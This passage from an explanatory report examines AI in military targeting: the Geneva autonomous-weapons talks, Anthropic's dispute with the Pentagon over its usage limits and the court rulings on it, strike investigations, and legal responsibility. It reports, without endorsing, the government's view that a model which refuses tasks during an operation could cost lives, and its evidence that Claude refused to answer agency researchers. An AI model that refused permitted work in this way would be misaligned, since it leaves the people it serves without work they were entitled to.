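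### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At its review conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the parties agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument but did not agree that it would be binding. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said states would first write the text and then decide whether to make it binding, non-binding or a mixture of the two, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*.

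About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports, citing Reuters, that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one state can block the rest. In October, a UN General Assembly committee, where a majority is enough, had backed a call to negotiate an instrument, with 163 states in support. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because a state can favour an instrument without wanting it to be binding.

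*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, because the mandate goes beyond further discussion, building on possible elements of a text that a group of government experts had already agreed on, but states have left the most contested decision until last.

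The Red Cross proposes a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot predict, and those that target people directly. It would restrict all others, for instance by limiting the types of target and the area and duration of use. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

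The ban on targeting people would keep autonomous weapons from making the hardest judgement, which is telling a fighter from a farmer. It would not cover software that makes the same judgement and sends the person's name to an officer. A state could comply with the treaty by adding an approval button, without giving the person who presses it any more time or evidence.

The General Assembly has a separate process for military AI in general. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution asking states for their views on the subject, with a focus on matters other than autonomous weapons. A second resolution, a year later, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. This process clearly covers decision support, but its resolutions are not binding and it has no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The Red Cross's advice on decision support is also less strict than its proposals on weapons. It asks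 that such software assist human judgement without replacing it.

### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's answer

AI companies can set their own limits through contracts and by training a model to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic allowed US defence and intelligence agencies to use its model Claude, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January 2026 Hegseth directed the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February. On 3 March he declared Claude a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

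Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The image-recognition failures described earlier support his caution, but they concern vision software and do not measure Claude's errors.

The company's limits did not stop US forces from using Claude for targeting in the Iran campaign, where people approved the strikes. That use was already affecting who might be attacked, and the dispute was about a use that went beyond it.

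The government holds that the state decides which lawful uses to make of a tool it has bought. A supplier answers to its owners, not voters, and a model that refused a task during an operation could lead to deaths. NSPM-11 turns this position into policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on.

This argument has merit, especially for a system already in use in a battle. But "lawful" has no single agreed meaning in this field; the United States and the Red Cross, for example, disagree about whether an armed group's cook may be attacked. A company that agrees to "any lawful use" by the Pentagon therefore accepts, in practice, the Pentagon's interpretation of the law.

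Courts have ruled differently on two designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, each made under a different statute. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held one unlawful, finding that the government wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

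The majority pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and held that the department could reasonably fear further ones. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said the company's motives did not matter. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government had evidence that Claude refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic thought a possible operation would breach its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes weaknesses in that record, because Anthropic had since resolved the refusals and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did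 not treat openly stated restrictions as a supply chain risk.

Neither ruling depended on how often Claude makes mistakes. The appeals court considered a model unreliable if it might refuse a task, while Amodei worried about models performing the task wrongly. A model that never refuses would resolve the court's concern but could still describe a shepherd as someone planting a bomb.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court had not decided, and Morse thought a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.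 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it.

Other developers have moved towards the government's position. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's deadline passed, and said its models would not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. That limit is no stricter than the policy it refers to, and it does not restrict decision support either.

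Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower. It refers to companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, and it allows waivers of up to a year. Even so, few suppliers are likely to risk losing a large contract over a clause about targeting.

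### Reconstructing what the staff knew

Suppose a missile has killed the man in the shepherd's house, and his family says he never laid a bomb. An inquiry has to establish both who he was and what the attackers could have known before they fired.

The investigators would work in roughly this order:

1. Preserve the software version, the original video, the database entries and the staff's messages before anyone updates or deletes them.
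2. Rebuild the screens that each person saw, with times, and find out which parts of the file they opened.
3. Interview the staff separately, before they learn what the inquiry has found about the dead man.
4. Trace every fact in the target file back to its source.
5. Establish the man's identity and conduct from witnesses, local records and evidence at the site.

Keeping the fifth step separate from the others guards against hindsight. Once investigators know that he was a shepherd, the moment when the tracker lost him under the tree looks like an obvious warning, but the legal test is how that moment looked to someone who did not know.

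Stored output is much better evidence than a rerun of the software, which helps only if the army has kept the right version. The Pentagon has now replaced Claude, so an inquiry into a strike in Iran may no longer have the model that drafted the summary. Even the same language model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt.

A log may show that an officer opened the video, but not that he understood it. The inquiry would also need his training record and whatever he was told about error rates. If he mistook the false positive rate for the chance that the target was a civilian, the people who briefed him may be partly at fault.

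### Who can be held responsible

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if no individual is at fault, and using software does not change that. But victims have difficulty finding a court that will hear their claims. In the Kunduz case, Germany's highest civil court held that the country's state liability law does not cover victims of military operations abroad, and American courts seldom review military decisions of this kind.

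Criminal responsibility requires more than a mistake. An operator who honestly and reasonably relied on a convincing file has probably committed no crime. A commander who knew that most flags were wrong and still ordered staff to approve them in seconds is much more likely to be criminally responsible, because the choice of flagging threshold and review pace can itself be reckless.

Commanders can also be liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. That rule works badly here because, if every operator made an honest error, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented, however many civilians died. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander's own decisions were criminal.

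Developers are further removed and seldom know about individual strikes. Their contracts may leave the customer in charge of the data, as Palantir said of the records behind Minab. US law also gives military contractors considerable protection from civil claims. A developer that hid known error rates would be easier to hold liable than one that delivered what the army had ordered.

### Why disclosure matters

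People outside the armed forces can't check AI's role in a strike if they don't know it was used. After the al-Qaim strike, the US military said that it could not tell whether AI had played a part. Without that information, a victim's family can't ask for the right records, and researchers can't separate strikes that used AI from those that didn't.

Armed forces have a legitimate reason for some secrecy. If an armed group learns which phone habits raise a person's score, its members will change their habits, and civilians who keep the old ones may then stand out. But an army can disclose that software found, ranked or checked a target without revealing the features the software used or the score threshold. It could publish this after a delay and give the details to investigators with security clearance.

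### Three positions

| Position | Main reason | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Existing law is enough if states apply it | The duties to distinguish and verify already cover every tool | States mostly check themselves, in secret |
| States need binding limits on decision support | Speed and volume can reduce verification to a formality | Software is hard to define in a treaty and hard to inspect |
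| No one should become a target through data profiling | Resembling a fighter is not the same as fighting | Analysts have long inferred membership from patterns, with or without AI |

The Minab strike partly supports the first position. The law already required the attackers to check the building, and a new treaty would not have updated the database. But the position depends on states applying the law, which is a lot to assume when the investigation is secret and the offices that should have checked have lost their staff.

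Binding limits could turn the general duty to verify into requirements that an inspector can check, such as a second source of a different kind or a maximum number of files per reviewer. Opponents fear that an enemy would ignore such limits and act faster. Being slower is a real disadvantage against missile launchers, which may move within minutes, but much less of one when the target is a man asleep at home.

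The case against profiling rests on the low base rates and the Human Rights Watch objection described earlier. A complete ban would be hard to apply, because an analyst who notices without software that a man keeps visiting a commander is also using a pattern. A ban might also stop armies from using software to find reasons to spare someone.

A narrower rule would let a force use a profile to start an inquiry but never as evidence for an attack. To test whether the force had followed the rule, investigators could remove everything derived from the profile from the target file and ask whether the remaining evidence would have justified the strike.
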